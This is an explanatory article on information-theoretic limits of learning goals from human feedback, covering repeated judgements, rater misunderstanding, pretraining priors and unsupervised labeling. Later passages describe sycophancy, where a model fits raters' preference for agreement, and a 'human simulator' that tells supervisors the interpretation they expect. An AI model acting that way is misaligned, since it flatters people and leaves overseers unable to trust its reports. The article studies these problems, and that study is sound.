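Feedback can come very close to this bound. If it names the right goal 40% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, it carries about 3.03 bits, and a model that follows it will be wrong 60% of the time. Most feedback with the same capacity does much worse. A rating on an eight-point scale carries at most 3 bits, but a model that sees only the rating can respond with at most eight different goals, one for each rating, so it will choose the right one less than 1% of the time.

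### Whether more labels can help

The number of labels does not appear in the bound, so Cao concludes that more labels alone can't lower the error below it. This is because every item in Cao's setup has a new target, drawn independently of the others, and the model gets one piece of feedback about it. For example, if each of a shop's thousand customers secretly wants one of 1,024 products, chosen independently, feedback from 999 of them reveals nothing about what the last one wants.

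If the goal stays the same, repeated judgements can add up. When their errors are independent, m judgements can together carry up to mC bits, and the bound becomes

p ≥ 1 − (mC + 1)/log₂ M.

For 1,024 goals and 3 bits per judgement, the lower bound on the error rate falls from 60% with one judgement to 30% with two and zero with three. A bound of zero means only that success is not ruled out. Suppose that in each judgement the supervisor names the right goal with 40% probability and otherwise names a random wrong one. After ten judgements, the right goal comes up at least twice with a probability of about 95%, while the chance that any wrong goal comes up twice is below 2%, so the model can usually pick the right one. Weak labels identified the right rule among a million in much the same way.

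The errors won't be independent if the person misunderstands the goal. Suppose someone has a mistaken idea of what they want, which contains only 3 bits about their real goal, and they base every label on that idea. By the data processing inequality, even a million labels carry at most 3 bits about the goal, and the error stays at 60% or more.

Real training mixes these cases. A company's general standards of helpfulness apply to many conversations, so feedback about them can accumulate. What a particular user means by an ambiguous request is closer to a fresh target, although the user can clarify it if asked. Nobody has measured the relevant capacities for human feedback, and Cao leaves this to future work.

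Cao also suggests that the limit may help explain sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. Once a model has learned everything the feedback contains about the goal, further training can improve its score only by fitting other regularities in the feedback, such as a rater's preference for agreement. That would push the model towards simulating its raters. Cao shows that this explanation fits earlier reports of sycophancy but does not test it.

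### What pretraining already supplies

The bound starts from 1,024 equally likely goals, as if the model knew nothing about people. A pretrained model has read a great deal about what people want. If that knowledge rules out all but 64 of the goals and leaves those equally likely, the lowest possible error after one 3-bit judgement is

1 − 4/log₂ 64 = 1/3.

If it leaves 16, the bound falls to zero. The feedback then has to supply only the information that the model lacks.

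The results for ICM suggest that pretraining supplies a lot. In the comparison of helpful and harmless answers, a model trained on its own labels agreed with a majority of four people slightly more often than one trained on individual people's labels. Wen and colleagues then used a version of the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used the description "more helpful, harmless, and honest" to generate labels for 5,000 pairs of answers, and trained the assistant with a reward model built from those labels. A second assistant was trained with a reward model built from Anthropic's high-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average, with the unsupervised assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored them, so the comparison measures agreement with that model's standards.

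People still supplied the description, which told the model which of its many learned concepts to apply. The description may take few bits, but pretraining can't replace them. The poem experiment failed because the researchers withheld the fact that they liked the sun, which they could have stated in one sentence.

Knowledge of what people generally want can also mislead a model about a particular person. If pretraining narrows 1,024 possible goals to 16 and the person's goal is not among them, a model that considers only those 16 will always be wrong, however much feedback it gets. A model that gives unusual goals a small probability can still learn them, but it will need more feedback than it would for common goals.

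Wen and colleagues expect that when developers use such methods for alignment, people will still write the principles the model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended. To check the interpretation, a supervisor might ask the model how it would apply a principle to a difficult case. A direct translator would describe the interpretation it uses, while a human simulator would describe the one the supervisor expects. To tell them apart, the supervisor would need to see what the model does in such cases or find evidence in its internal activity.
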